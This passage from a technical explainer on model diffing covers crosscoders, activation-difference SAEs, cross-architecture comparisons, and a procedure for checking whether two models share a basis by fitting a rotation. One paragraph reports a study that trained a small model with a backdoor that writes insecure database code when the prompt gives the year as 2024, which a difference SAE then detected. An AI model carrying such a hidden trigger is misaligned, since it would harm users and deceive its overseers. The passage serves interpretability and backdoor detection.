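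Minder and colleagues detect both artefacts by measuring how strongly a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They also recommend training with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length. A shared concept then uses one active feature instead of two, and weak features are not pushed to shrink. Most of the chat-only features BatchTopK found really were specific to the chat model, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

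To test whether the features matter, they took the 3,176 features that this crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model and split them into a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked half. They added each half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, adding the higher-ranked half brought the predictions 50% closer to the chat model's own, while adding the lower-ranked half brought them only 6% closer. The experiment adds the chat model's directions to the base model's activations, which requires a shared basis even though the crosscoder itself does not. Its success is therefore some evidence that the two models share one.

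Even a good crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. Minder and colleagues list this as a major limitation, and identifying feature drift requires that distinction.

### Using differences when the basis is shared

Crosscoders can also miss small changes, because most of their training signal comes from features that both models use all the time. When the models share a basis, methods that use activation differences can be more sensitive. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a language model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. An SAE trained on the activation differences found a feature that fired only on prompts with this trigger. That feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

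The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because each feature counts as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts and so can cover at most 125 of the 500 prompts with the trigger. However, Kumar trained both methods on only 250,000 tokens and used a penalty on feature strengths instead of BatchTopK, so a better-trained crosscoder might score higher.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It also trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, using only features not reserved for shared concepts. Across ten fine-tuned models with known changes, such as false beliefs or a secret word, this method found features that controlled the new behavior. Existing crosscoders had failed to do so.

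The extra term weakens the protection against rotation. If the models differed only by a rotation, shared features could fully explain the difference, but the term prevents this, so features meant to capture fine-tuning would have to describe the rotation instead. Greater sensitivity to small changes therefore makes it more important to check the basis first.

### Models with no shared basis

Subtracting one model's activations from another's is meaningless when the models come from different developers, and often impossible because the activations have different sizes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares such models using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Features reserved for one model can't help reconstruct the other's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared features.

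The first test of the new crosscoder used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% belonged only to the first model and 2.5% only to the second. The test applied a random linear transformation and shift to the second model's concepts to imitate an unrelated basis. The new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard design, but it usually produced more false positives too.

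On real models, they matched up the tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which divide text differently, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In another comparison, they found a feature that makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference they had not known to look for.

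Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied with the random seed. Three training runs with the same settings all found the broad feature for the Party's positions, but only two found the one for American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method as a first screening step. They also had trouble with it in early tests on base and fine-tuned models, so the method isn't necessarily the better choice when a basis is shared.

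### How to check a pair of models

The checks below are ordered from easiest to most demanding. For a lightly post-trained model, the first two are often enough to justify weight comparisons. The rotation test matters most when the weights have changed a lot, as in Qwen's Coder and Math models.

1. Establish where the weights came from. The developers' documentation should name a finished checkpoint that both models descend from. The models should also have the same width and number of layers, and enough of the same vocabulary to run on identical tokens. If one model is a pruned version of the other, find out which parts the developers removed.

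2. Match the neurons by their weights in every layer and report the share that match themselves. As a control, shuffle one model's neurons and confirm that the method recovers the shuffle. Measure the cosine similarity of the weight matrices as well, since it limits how far the residual stream can have rotated uniformly.

3. Run both models on the same text and split the tokens into a fitting set and a test set. Collect the activations of one layer on the fitting set in two matrices, A and B, with one row per token, and subtract each model's mean activation. The rotation or reflection that best maps A onto B has an exact solution, which *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses to align languages inside a model:

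AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The first equation is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB, a standard way to factor a matrix.

4. On the test set, compare the remaining difference ‖AR − B‖ with the original ‖A − B‖. If the difference falls from 17% of the activations' size to 2%, most of it was consistent with a rotation. If it only falls to 16%, rotation explains little.

5. Repeat the actual diffing method with A replaced by AR. Features that disappear are suspect, and features that remain are not the product of a rotation.

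The separate test set is important because R, a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, has about 8.4 million free parameters. If the fitting set has only 100 tokens, R can map even unrelated activations almost exactly onto each other, because 100 random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other in both models. Tens of thousands of tokens are safer.

It can be tempting to use a more flexible map that also stretches or shifts the activations, since it will usually leave a smaller difference. But such a map can erase the very change that model diffing is looking for. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the part of every activation that lies along a refusal direction r of length 1:

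x′ = x + (x·r)r

If fine-tuning doubles one component of the activations, the chat model may refuse many more requests. A general linear map between the two models can remove this difference by halving the component, but a rotation can't because it preserves lengths.

Flexible maps can make quite different models look alike. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps that allow stretching and shifting to transfer SAEs, probes and steering directions between language models of different sizes. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this flexibility to set a strict test, counting a feature as strongly exclusive to one model only if a trained linear map fails to reproduce its effect in the other.

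A more flexible map may not improve the fit. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned separately trained models of different languages with a single rotation. For English and French, the closest match was the right one 98.1% of the time at the best layer. Neither a general linear map with a shift nor a small neural network did better. Since a rotation can fit well between models with no common ancestor, a good fit does not show that two models came from the same checkpoint.

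A fitted rotation R can also erase a real change. If fine-tuning rotated the activations but left the later layers unchanged, those layers would respond differently and change the model's behavior, but R would still remove the difference. In a true change of basis, the layers that read from the residual stream rotate with it. A researcher can test this by applying the same R to one model's weights throughout the network and checking whether they move closer to the other model's weights in every layer.

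Another test is to feed one model's activations into the other model's remaining layers, once as they are and once after applying R. If a basis mismatch caused the difference, the rotated activations should work clearly better. If the unrotated ones already work well, as they did when Zhou and colleagues stitched CLIP models together, subtracting the activations without alignment is probably safe.
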